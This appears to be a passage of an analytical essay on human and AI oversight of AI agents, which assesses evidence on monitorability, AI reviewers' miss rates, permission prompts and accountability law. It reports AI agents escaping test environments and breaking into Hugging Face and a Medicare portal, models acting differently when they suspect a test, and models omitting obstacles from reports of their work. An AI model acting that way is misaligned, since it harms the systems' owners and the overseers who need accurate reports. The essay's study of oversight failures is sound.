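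Changing a model's reasoning setting can matter as much as changing the model. Astra's reasoning is much shorter than Sol's at medium effort, where the difference in monitorability is especially large. If the benefits office switched from high to medium effort to save money, its caseworkers might have much less reasoning to read. The guarantee's version clause should therefore specify the reasoning setting. The office could also treat missing reasoning as a lapsed condition, so that any suspension without reasoning waits for a caseworker's approval.

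Later models may write even less. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses "looped Transformers", a design in which a model can do more of its processing internally. OpenAI is fairly confident that the design didn't cause the change in how well Astra controls its reasoning. The safety experts Fortune quotes worried mainly that other companies would take the idea further until nobody could read a model's reasoning. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, called for an industry-wide standard on monitorability. *Learning to Be Monitored* proposes three training methods to reverse the trend by making reasoning more revealing. But on 2 December 2026, AISI reported that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening in its own tests.

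Even a recent test may not represent everyday use. In a November OpenAI study described by Exame, six models wrote that they suspected an evaluation in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, depending on the model, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% in real coding work. If a model reasons differently when it suspects a test, its score may not apply to ordinary work.

### Interfaces that overload the overseer

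In August 2026, Mitchell and colleagues argued that current agents overwhelm their overseers and give them no independent view of what the agent did. An agent's overseer is usually also its user, who wants the job finished but has to judge whether each step is safe. The relevant details are spread across components that can change or disappear before anyone looks. Overseers also rely on shortcuts. Experienced programmers, for example, treat an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it will do and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests.

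The interface makes this worse because it mostly shows what the agent reports about itself. Mitchell and colleagues add that developers often use people's approvals to train and evaluate agents. If tired overseers approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training could lead agents to produce more of it.

Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a person only has to evaluate a search engine's results but has to authorise an agent's actions while following a plan with many steps. In response to the objection that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, they accept that better tools are necessary but doubt that any interface can make up for a long shift or an overseer who doesn't know the work.

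This position paper draws on other people's studies and on users' accounts of their own fatigue. It doesn't measure how many faults people miss with different interfaces, and the training loop is a plausible hypothesis that still needs evidence. The point about independence is easier to check, because an inspector can ask where each item on the screen came from. If the agent wrote all of them, a reviewer has nothing on the screen to check a false report against. The benefits office could fix this by showing the original payslip beside the agent's description of it.

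The paper also suggests grouping related actions so that a person can compare the state of the files before and after. At high-stakes moments, the interface could prompt the overseer to say what evidence would change their mind. Employers could track whether overseers look for more information as the stakes rise, although this is a form of workplace surveillance and people may learn to click just to look diligent.

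### AI-written summaries and AI reviewers

Summaries and AI reviewers let one person cover far more work. A summary shortens a long record so that a person has time to read it, while an AI reviewer reads everything and passes on what looks suspicious. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a system in which several layers of software examine a model's internal activity, reasoning and actions before alerting a person. OpenAI says that in September 2026 a model reached the live internet during training and the system flagged it within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while training was still running.

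OpenAI also ran the new system on the records of an earlier incident in which its agents had breached the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. In this replay, the new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. No team of people could have read all that activity as it happened. But OpenAI already knew about the incident when it ran the replay, and neither case shows how many problems the system misses.

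In other tests, reviewers missed many violations. In a security simulation that AISI ran, GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. According to Exame, it failed to flag 19% of them when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI's system card doesn't give the number of records or explain the difference. A plausible justification may make an AI reviewer more lenient, as it can with people. In OpenAI's September tests, by contrast, monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only actions. An organisation therefore can't assume that giving its reviewer more information will help.

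AISI also warns that models from the same family may share blind spots. It couldn't fully explore this because OpenAI had temporarily asked it to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models. AISI said the restriction made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

An AI reviewer adds another probability to the benefits office's calculation. Suppose it reads all 600 proposals and passes 90 to the three caseworkers. If it misses 19% of the wrong suspensions, about 24 of the 30 reach the caseworkers, who stop 17 at their usual hit rate, compared with three if they picked cases at random. If it misses 51%, they stop about ten. Neither result is close to 95%, and better caseworkers couldn't reach that level, because they can't stop a suspension they never see. To leave room for the 24 wrong suspensions, the reviewer can flag no more than 66 of the 570 sound ones, a false-alarm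 rate of just under 12%.

Summaries can leave out faults in the same way, especially if the agent writes its own. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, states that the company's two new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. An office that upgraded could therefore receive less complete summaries from an otherwise more capable agent.

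To test either tool, the office should plant faults in the underlying files before the summary or review. It should count how many faults are still visible in what the caseworkers receive, and how many the caseworkers stop within four hours. Planting errors in the finished summary would test the caseworkers but not the tool. The combined process has to meet the same 95% hit rate and 5% false-alarm rate as caseworkers working alone. The office should also compare the combined process with the same three people working without the tool, because the tool might be worth using even if it can't support the guarantee.

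The faults need to be more varied than in a test of 20 caseworkers, because a single AI reviewer that misreads one payslip will probably misread every similar one. Some should be mistakes that the agent has actually made and that experts found without AI help, since a related model is most likely to overlook those. The office would have to repeat the test whenever the supplier changed the agent or its reviewer.

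## What records of deployed systems show

The benefits office can run a seeded-fault test only now and then, but its caseworkers leave records every day. The software can log how many suspensions they stop, how long each file stays open, how long it waited in the queue and how often the office later reverses a decision. These records are easy to collect and cover everyday work under normal pressure, but a wrong suspension that nobody notices looks the same in the log as a correct one.

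### Why a low override rate is ambiguous

The override rate is the share of a system's outputs that overseers reject or change. Suppose caseworkers in two offices each review 1,000 suspensions and stop ten, nine of them mistaken and one sound. Both offices have an override rate of 1%. But if the agent made ten mistakes in the first office and 100 in the second, the hit rate is 90% in the first and 9% in the second. A manager who sees only the override rate can't tell the two offices apart.

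If $p$ is the share of outputs that are wrong, and $H$ and $F$ are the hit rate and false-alarm rate, then

$$\text{override rate} = pH + (1-p)F$$

The log supplies the left-hand side, which isn't enough to work out three unknowns on the right.

If each office seeded 100 faults, the first office's caseworkers would stop about 90 and the second's about nine. Alternatively, experts could decide a sample of the approved cases again, without seeing the agent's proposal or the caseworker's decision. Each office let through 990 suspensions. In the first office one of these was wrong, so experts who reviewed 200 would probably find no errors. In the second office 91 were wrong, so they should find about 18.

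A blind review can find kinds of fault that nobody thought to seed. It can also give a rough estimate of how many faults everybody missed, by a method biologists use to count fish. Suppose a caseworker finds 20 faults in a set of files, a second reviewer finds 24 in the same files, and 16 are on both lists. The caseworker found 16 of the second reviewer's 24, or two-thirds. If the caseworker also found two-thirds of all the faults, there are about 30 in total. The two people found 28 between them, so about two remain. The estimate is too low if both people tend to miss the same faults.

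Other records are ambiguous too:

| Record | Reassuring explanation | Worrying explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Few overrides | The agent is rarely wrong | Caseworkers approve files unread |
| Little time per case | The cases are simple | Nobody has time to check them |
| A short queue | There are enough caseworkers | Cases are skipping review |
| Few later reversals | The decisions were sound | Claimants don't know how to appeal |

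### Scores that staff rarely change

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases, according to Panoptykon, a Polish digital-rights organisation. Critics blamed clerks' lack of time, fear of supervisors and belief that the score was objective. The low rate is consistent with these explanations, but clerks may also have looked at the results and agreed with them. Nobody could count the mistakes clerks missed, because there was no agreed correct group for each person.

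A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made it possible to separate these explanations. Staff on the county's child-welfare hotline use a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate, and for a time the software showed them some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the displayed scores with the correct ones and reported in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. The fault was in effect an accidental seeded-fault test, and the result is good evidence that people don't always defer to a score.

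### The nH Predict lawsuit

nH Predict is a program that estimates, among other things, how long a patient will stay in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. In 2023, patients and the families of patients who had died sued the insurer UnitedHealth Group and its subsidiary naviHealth. They allege that the companies used the program in place of doctors to deny coverage under Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the US health insurance scheme for older people.

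The companies deny this. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, who can approve care but can't refuse it. They refer doubtful cases to about 122 doctors, who decide each one individually and, the company says, without relying on nH Predict. Coordinators use the program to plan a patient's discharge and to help set dates for reviewing whether the patient still needs to stay.

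Even if this account is accurate, the program could affect who loses coverage. A doctor can refuse further care only after a coordinator refers the case, so an earlier review date can mean an earlier refusal. UnitedHealth says coordinators set these dates using their own clinical judgment. To check how much difference that judgment makes, an investigator would need to compare the dates implied by the program's estimates with the dates coordinators chose.

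Staff targets would make such a comparison harder to interpret. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* relays a report by the health news site STAT that, according to internal documents, managers set a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the program projected. No court has ruled on this claim. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. A target for each patient would therefore leave staff almost no discretion, while a target for the average would let them give one patient five more days only if they took about five days from others. In both cases, staff who met the target would produce a record of close agreement with the program, whether or not its estimates were good.

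The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents dating back to November 2017 on the evaluation, pay and discipline of coordinators and doctors who make recommendations on this care. The company must also produce its AI review board's documents on nH Predict. These records could show whether staff had a reason to agree with the program.

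The order also cites a finding by Senate investigators that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This finding doesn't show that the extra denials were wrong, or that nH Predict caused the increase, because naviHealth took over much of the review process at the same time.

The reversal rate on appeal reveals little about how many denials were wrong overall, because few patients appeal and those with strong cases are probably more likely to. The patients' complaint alleges that more than 90% of appealed denials were overturned, but also that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If both figures are right, every 10,000 denials lead to about 20 appeals, of which patients win about 18, and the other 9,980 denials are never reviewed on appeal.

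The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota has not decided whether the companies used nH Predict to make coverage decisions. The surviving claims mainly concern whether UnitedHealth broke a promise in its insurance documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make those decisions. In May 2026 the court reset the timetable for deciding whether the case can proceed as a class action (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). In August the two sides were still arguing over the companies' formal answer to the complaint (*Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026).

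### Just over a second per claim

ProPublica reported in 2023 that, according to internal documents, doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had picked out claims in which the treatment did not match an approved diagnosis, and doctors signed the refusals in batches. The reviews took about 100 hours in total, compared with the 60,000 hours they would have taken at the benefits office's 12 minutes per case. Cigna replied that the process sped up payment for routine procedures and took place after patients had received treatment.

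If the figures are accurate, nobody can have read each file carefully. The figures don't show how many refusals were wrong, since the software may have applied the insurer's rules correctly. Long review times would be much weaker evidence that anyone had read the files.

### How people supervise coding agents

Developers of AI agents can see how thousands of people supervise the same product. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask for permission before it runs a command, and users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But they reject 39% of the plans it presents, when they are judging an approach rather than one command after another. Users may reject a plan because they want something different, so the 39% doesn't measure how well they spot danger.

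Many users also loosen the controls. By June 2026, nearly half of command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule letting certain commands run without a permission prompt, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. The share of users with such a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

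An earlier Anthropic study, from February 2026, compared new and experienced users. New users let the agent work without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, The Decoder reports, and people who had used it for about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in roughly 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, according to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*. A turn is the work the agent does between one message from the user and the next.

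One reading is that people supervise differently as they gain experience, and not necessarily less. A beginner approves each step at a gate and seldom needs to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent run and relies on the switch. This is plausible, and it is a good reason not to judge oversight by counting approvals, since an experienced programmer who reads the finished change may well catch more mistakes than a beginner who approves forty commands.

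The interruption rates are weak support for it, though. Suppose a beginner's turns contain ten actions on average and an experienced user's contain 30. The beginner then interrupts once in 200 actions and the experienced user about once in 333. Beginners can also refuse an action at the prompt, which may make an interruption unnecessary. People who are still using a product after 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reprints text from the study, notes that Claude Code's default settings required approval for each action, so some of the change may reflect users adjusting the settings to their preferences. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, which could mean that the agent had improved or that people were watching it less closely.

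Anthropic tested whether people notice dangerous commands by paying 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent and replacing one permission request in each session with an obviously dangerous one. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, in which an AI classifier rather than the user checks the agent's actions, blocked 89% of the same commands.

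This is strong evidence that frequent requests can become a formality. But the testers worked in an environment set up for the study, where a mistake couldn't damage anything of theirs, so programmers protecting their own work might do better. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, and people miss more faults when faults are rare. Anthropic was arguing for its own product, and it published no false-alarm rate from the experiment for either the testers or the classifier.

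The results also show that a second check can add little when both reviewers miss the same things. The classifier let through 116 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those, or 5%. Adding a person after the classifier would therefore have raised the share blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The fish-counting method would have underestimated how many commands got past both. The testers caught 143 commands and the classifier caught 937, including 137 that both caught, which implies that both missed about 35, but they actually missed 110.

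Anthropic also reports that, among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the harm. Users chose the mode themselves, perhaps according to the task, so the mode may not explain the difference.

Other developers are moving in the same direction. Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, says that about 7% of chats in its automatic-review mode interrupt the user at least once. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's version, in which the agent stops for human approval about 200 times less often than in manual mode. OpenAI's AI reviewer approves around 99% of the actions it examines. As with a human reviewer, such a high approval rate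 could mean either that the agent behaves well or that the reviewer is lax.

### When the amount of code doubles

The fullest record of how review changes under pressure comes from one software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues usually review before it is merged into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

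By the end, each active developer was writing 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. The total number had grown 3.1 times, because more people were contributing, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times. Each reviewer's load therefore doubled. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
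| A review with a human-written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

These percentages are shares of a growing total. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 by April 2026. On that scale, the number that drew a human comment rose from about 39 to 65, while the number that no other person reviewed rose from about 11 to 99.

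The usual signs of trouble changed little. The share of pull requests that developers merged gradually fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid earlier changes fell slightly. He and colleagues also found that, within a week of merging, AI-written changes were 5.3 percentage points more likely than other changes to be followed by a bug fix from the same author. The AI-written changes were also 4.8 points more likely to be followed by a new feature, so these developers seem to have been busier in general.

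He and colleagues reasonably interpret this as evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it isn't evidence that review still works. A merge rate mostly records what reviewers let through, so careless approval would keep it high. Developers undo a change only after somebody notices a problem, and security holes or code that is hard to maintain may go unnoticed for years. The changes that carried the company's label for AI-written code may also have been safer than others.

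Better code could also hide worse review. Suppose 10 in 100 changes used to contain a defect and reviewers caught six of them, so four got through. If AI tools cut the defects to five and reviewers now catch only one, four still get through. The rate of undone changes would stay the same even though the share of defects that reviewers caught had fallen from 60% to 20%. Only seeded defects or a blind second review could show whether this had happened.

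The comment figures don't show how careful the review was either, because a reviewer can read closely and approve without comment, or comment only on formatting. Waiting times are a better reason for concern. At the peak in 2025, the slowest tenth of pull requests took at least 66 hours to complete, and the figure later fell. But among pull requests that received a human comment, the same figure peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the rise in volume. Waiting times improved overall because more changes bypassed this kind of review, so a manager who tracked only the average wait would have seen a recovery.

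Less clear evidence suggests a similar change elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines many code repositories, including 332 that were active in every quarter studied. In those 332, people reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than other pull requests, by 3 to 12 percentage points. The gap was no longer consistent when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for much of it. Human comments per thousand lines of code also declined.

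*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* found that AI-written changes took about 20% longer to merge after first human review than comparable changes by the same author in the same month. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged faster on average than people's, although those from four of the five agents received more comments. The faster merges may partly reflect easier tasks, as the study suggests for one agent, OpenAI's Codex, so time to merge is a poor measure of how carefully people reviewed the changes.

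### Checking the conditions of a guarantee

Field records are most useful for showing that an organisation has broken the conditions of its own guarantee. The benefits office tested its caseworkers at 30 cases a day and 12 minutes a case. If the log shows that someone decided 80 cases in one day, the test results don't apply to that day's work, even if nobody knows how many mistakes got through.

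Records of deployed systems also reveal pressures that a short experiment would struggle to reproduce. Volunteers who spend an afternoon in a laboratory don't have a manager's target to meet or two years of growing workload behind them, and they have little time to write rules that switch off approval prompts. Logs can show how these conditions change over time if the organisation records changes in settings and targets along with the decisions. Settings matter because they can affect which requests people see. For example, after Anthropic made auto mode the default for many users in August 2026, a change in the approval rate could mean only that people were seeing different requests.

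The logs can't show how many faults nobody caught. If 40 claimants complain and turn out to be right, the office knows that at least 40 wrong suspensions got through, but not whether the total was 45 or 400. If complaints fall the next year, caseworkers may have improved, or fewer claimants may have thought it worth complaining.

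## What it means to name a decision owner

Suppose the benefits office's log shows that a caseworker had 80 files to check on the day she let a wrong suspension through. She might have to answer for the mistake, or the manager who allowed that workload might, or both. People at very different levels answered for two real failures of human control. In Arizona, the woman at the wheel pleaded guilty to a crime and her employer faced no charges. In Australia, where a company took weeks to notice what its AI agent had done, one of its executives flew in to apologise.

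### The driver and the company in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was there to take over if the car made a mistake. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. By the time the software recognised that a crash was imminent, avoiding it would have taken harder braking than Uber allowed the system to use, and Uber's design left such emergencies to the driver.

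Vasquez was looking down towards her phone. She looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The car's alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, so she could have reacted in time only by watching the road. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe, and named her failure to monitor the road and the car as the probable cause.

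The investigators also found many faults with the company. Uber had switched off Volvo's built-in collision warning and emergency braking without fully replacing them. Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, and those features avoided the crash in 17. Uber had also cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. A camera recorded the drivers, but the company rarely looked at the recordings. The NTSB listed as contributing causes Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and failure to deal with their complacency, along with Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk and Arizona's lax oversight of testing. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by Uber (Insurance Journal, 2019).

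Only the driver, Vasquez, faced criminal charges. In 2019 a county attorney found no basis for charging Uber, which had settled with Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' supervised probation.

Visual Expert, a website about human perception in accidents, criticises the NTSB for naming Vasquez as the probable cause after finding so much fault with Uber. The label does seem to understate Uber's part. But the NTSB doesn't assign blame, and US law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages. Its findings are good evidence of what Vasquez and Uber could have done differently, but they offer little help in judging how much punishment each deserved.

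### Was the driver a moral crumple zone?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. Just as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, blaming that person protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected when the speed sensors iced up, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions they had rarely practised. Much of the later discussion focused on their errors.

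Vasquez only partly fits the description. She had a working brake and steering wheel, knew what her job was, and would probably have had enough time to react if she had been watching. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, she had causal power and could have gained epistemic access by looking up.

Vasquez may have lacked self-control, used here to mean the ability to keep doing the job. The NTSB described her long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. Uber had her watch alone for long, uneventful stretches, so the fault may lie partly in the job. She couldn't bring back the second driver or turn on Volvo's automatic emergency braking. Her managers could have done both, and they could have checked the recordings to see whether drivers were looking at their phones. Regular checks might have made the whole fleet safer,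 while closer attention from Vasquez would have made only her own car safer that night.

The crumple zone explains how the blame was divided better than it explains why Vasquez received any. She probably deserved some of it, but she had the least influence over the arrangement and was the only one prosecuted. That doesn't prove that prosecutors set out to protect Uber, though the effect on the driver is the same either way. A video of one person looking at a phone is much easier to present as a crime than staffing and design decisions made by many people.

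### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI had an internal agent research medical spending in Australia without the usual safeguards of its public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what happened next. On 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one government institute. It then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records or personal information.

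OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days later, after reviewing its agents' past activity. The company told the Australian government 29 days after that, on 10 September, by emailing an address where the public can report security problems to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. The agency's staff noticed the email about a day and a half later. The prime minister's office heard of it nine days after OpenAI sent it.

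OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at the start of his evidence to a parliamentary hearing on 6 October. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, had declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he added that staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to deal with technical staff on the other side.

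No individual overseer stood between the agent and the portal, so nobody became a crumple zone here. The blame went to the company. In November, California's attorney general also sued OpenAI, alleging that it failed to implement proper safeguards and oversight while testing its agents (Grande, 2026, *Calif. Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents' Attacks During Testing*). Elish's idea probably describes what can happen when somebody is close enough to the machine to absorb the blame. This case would count against it as a general law about automation.

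The case also shows why answering for a system afterwards is different from owning it. Kwon explained and apologised for what the company had done. A decision owner would have been the person who decided in June that this agent could run with access to the live internet, who would have received any warning about it and could have shut it down. The delays in reporting the breach suggest why such a person is needed. OpenAI's staff knew about it for weeks before anyone told the government, and Services Australia received the news in an inbox that staff checked once a day. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now monitors training in real time and notifies those affected before it fully understands an incident. OpenAI reported another breach to the state of New South Wales within 48 hours.

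### Overseer, owner, deployer and developer

People often treat these four roles as one when they ask who is responsible for an AI system. Each involves a different decision:

| Role | What they decide | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | How the system works, and for what uses to sell it | The software company |
| Deployer | Whether to use it, and for what | The office as an organisation |
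| Decision owner | Whether it may run now, how fast and with how many staff | The head of payments |
| Overseer | Whether to stop a particular output | The caseworkers |

Developers and deployers are usually organisations, and one organisation can be both, as Uber and OpenAI were when each ran a system it had built. In that case, no outside customer can refuse the product or ask for evidence that people can control it, so the company needs somebody inside who can.

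One person can be both owner and overseer if she controls the conditions she works under. A programmer who runs a coding agent on her own files chooses its permissions, its pace and how long she spends reading its changes. If she approves everything unread and loses her work, she is responsible for the loss. But someone else decides how many files a caseworker gets and how long she has for each. If her office names her as the decision owner, it makes her, like Vasquez, answerable for oversight under conditions she doesn't control.

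Even where combining the roles is reasonable, someone else should run the seeded-fault test, because few people can be trusted to plant the errors they are supposed to catch. It's also risky to name an owner whose bonus depends on the agent's savings.

An organisation can fill in this table and still leave the owner powerless, because it's easy to write responsibility into a job description without the power to act. FedScoop's *Just having a ‘human in the loop’ is not AI governance*, an opinion piece about US government agencies, argues that someone must have the power to suspend a system and require more review, and must also accept responsibility when things go wrong.

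### Two legal models

After the 2008 financial crisis, the UK found it hard to hold senior bankers to account because responsibility in large banks was spread over many committees. The Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in 2016 and later covered most financial firms, was designed to prevent this. A regulator has to approve each senior manager, and a written statement sets out what that person is responsible for. If the firm breaks a rule in that area, the regulator can penalise the manager, but only by showing that the manager didn't take the steps someone in that position could reasonably have been expected to take. Lawmakers originally planned to make managers prove they had acted reasonably, but dropped the idea before it took effect.

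The case of Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of the bank TSB, illustrates what reasonable steps involve. In 2018 the bank moved its customers to a new computer system, and many lost access to their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, fined Abarca £81,620. Although he had not written the software or run the migration, the regulator said he hadn't made sure that TSB properly supervised its supplier, including by getting enough assurance that the supplier was ready. A head of payments who accepts a software company's word that caseworkers will catch the agent's mistakes would make much the same error.

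The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 moves responsibility away from the person in the driving seat. Each authorised self-driving car has an "authorised self-driving entity", a company responsible for how the car drives itself. The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge", who can't be prosecuted for offences such as dangerous driving that arise from how the car drove itself. The user still has ordinary duties such as insuring the car. If the car signals the user to take over, they become responsible for the driving again once the time allowed for the handover runs out.

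If the company's car drives badly, the government can fine the company, order it to put things right, or suspend its authorisation, rather than simply prosecuting it as it would a driver. The company must also nominate a person responsible for the safety information it provides, and both the company and that person can be prosecuted if the information is false or incomplete.

Both laws try to place responsibility with whoever could have prevented the failure, even though one names an individual and the other protects one. A bank's senior manager can delay a migration. Someone watching a film in a self-driving car can't correct a mistake they have no reason to expect, but the company can redesign the car or withdraw it.

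The Automated Vehicles Act wouldn't have protected Vasquez, however. Its immunity covers cars that the government has authorised to drive themselves, and hers was a prototype that needed constant supervision. People who supervise unfinished systems can therefore still be held liable, even though their job is harder. If Uber had named a senior manager responsible for its road tests, that manager would have had to explain why the company removed the second driver and seldom looked at the recordings.

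Australia is considering a mixture of the two. In November 2026 its government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review that followed the Medicare breach. One is to consider a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if an AI model it developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company hadn't taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). The government also plans to create a regulator and require companies to report incidents, which has been voluntary until now (The Standard, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*).

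Existing law had led to little action. In September the prime minister said an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). By November the federal police hadn't opened an investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

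### Does being accountable make people check?

One reason to hold people accountable is that they may be more careful if they expect to explain themselves. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in 2000 with students who did a simulated flight task using an automated aid that sometimes missed events and sometimes gave wrong advice. The researchers told some students that they would have to justify their performance afterwards, and varied which part they would have to justify.

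Participants who expected to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions were less likely to overlook an event that the aid had missed and less likely to follow its bad advice. Making people answer for other parts of the task, such as how quickly they responded, didn't have this benefit. If the benefits office judges its caseworkers by how many files they clear, it is holding them accountable for the wrong thing.

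An earlier experiment by Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues, published in 1998, is less encouraging. They put 25 professional pilots in a simulator and told some of them that they would have to account for their performance, but this made no significant difference. Regardless of group, pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. Those pilots may have been more conscientious, so the result doesn't show that an employer could make pilots feel accountable. With only 25 pilots, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect. Professional pilots already answer for their flying, so the prospect of one more interview may have added little.

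In a 1999 review of research on accountability, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that being accountable improves people's thinking only under fairly specific conditions. People tend to think more critically if they know before they decide that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience that cares about accuracy and about how they reached their decision, and whose views they don't know. If they know what the audience wants to hear, they tend to say it. If they learn only after committing themselves that they are accountable, they tend to defend what they did.

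The office should tell the head of payments what she will have to explain, and to whom, before she allows the agent to run. An inquiry after a scandal may improve later decisions, but it comes too late to improve the one it examines. She should have to explain herself to someone who understands the tests and doesn't obviously want the agent switched on. A director who has already promised the savings would be a bad choice.

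All of this evidence concerns people who make decisions or check a machine themselves, so it doesn't show that naming a manager above them leads to fewer missed faults. Accountability also can't make up for what the job lacks, such as enough time or information that isn't on the screen.

### What the head of payments must be able to do

The better argument for naming an owner is that someone has to use the powers that keep the guarantee true. If the office wants the head of payments to answer for the agent, it has to give her those powers first. She also needs to understand the agent's limits and accept that others may hold her to account for its effects, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition requires, but she can't stop a suspension without the powers to do so.

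Suppose six of the 20 caseworkers call in sick on a Monday. The remaining 14 can check 70 proposals an hour, or 420 a day. If the agent keeps proposing 600 a day, 180 suspensions take effect each day without a check, and about nine of them are wrong. The head of payments has to be able to lower the agent's limit to 70 an hour that morning. If only the supplier can change the limit and it takes two days to respond, about 18 people wrongly lose their money while she waits, and it would be odd to call her the owner of the decisions made in that time.

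Sometimes she needs to restrict the agent instead of slowing it. If bad matches are concentrated among claimants with common surnames, she could exclude those claims and let the rest continue. In an emergency, she has to be able to stop the agent entirely without first getting permission from someone who may be unavailable.

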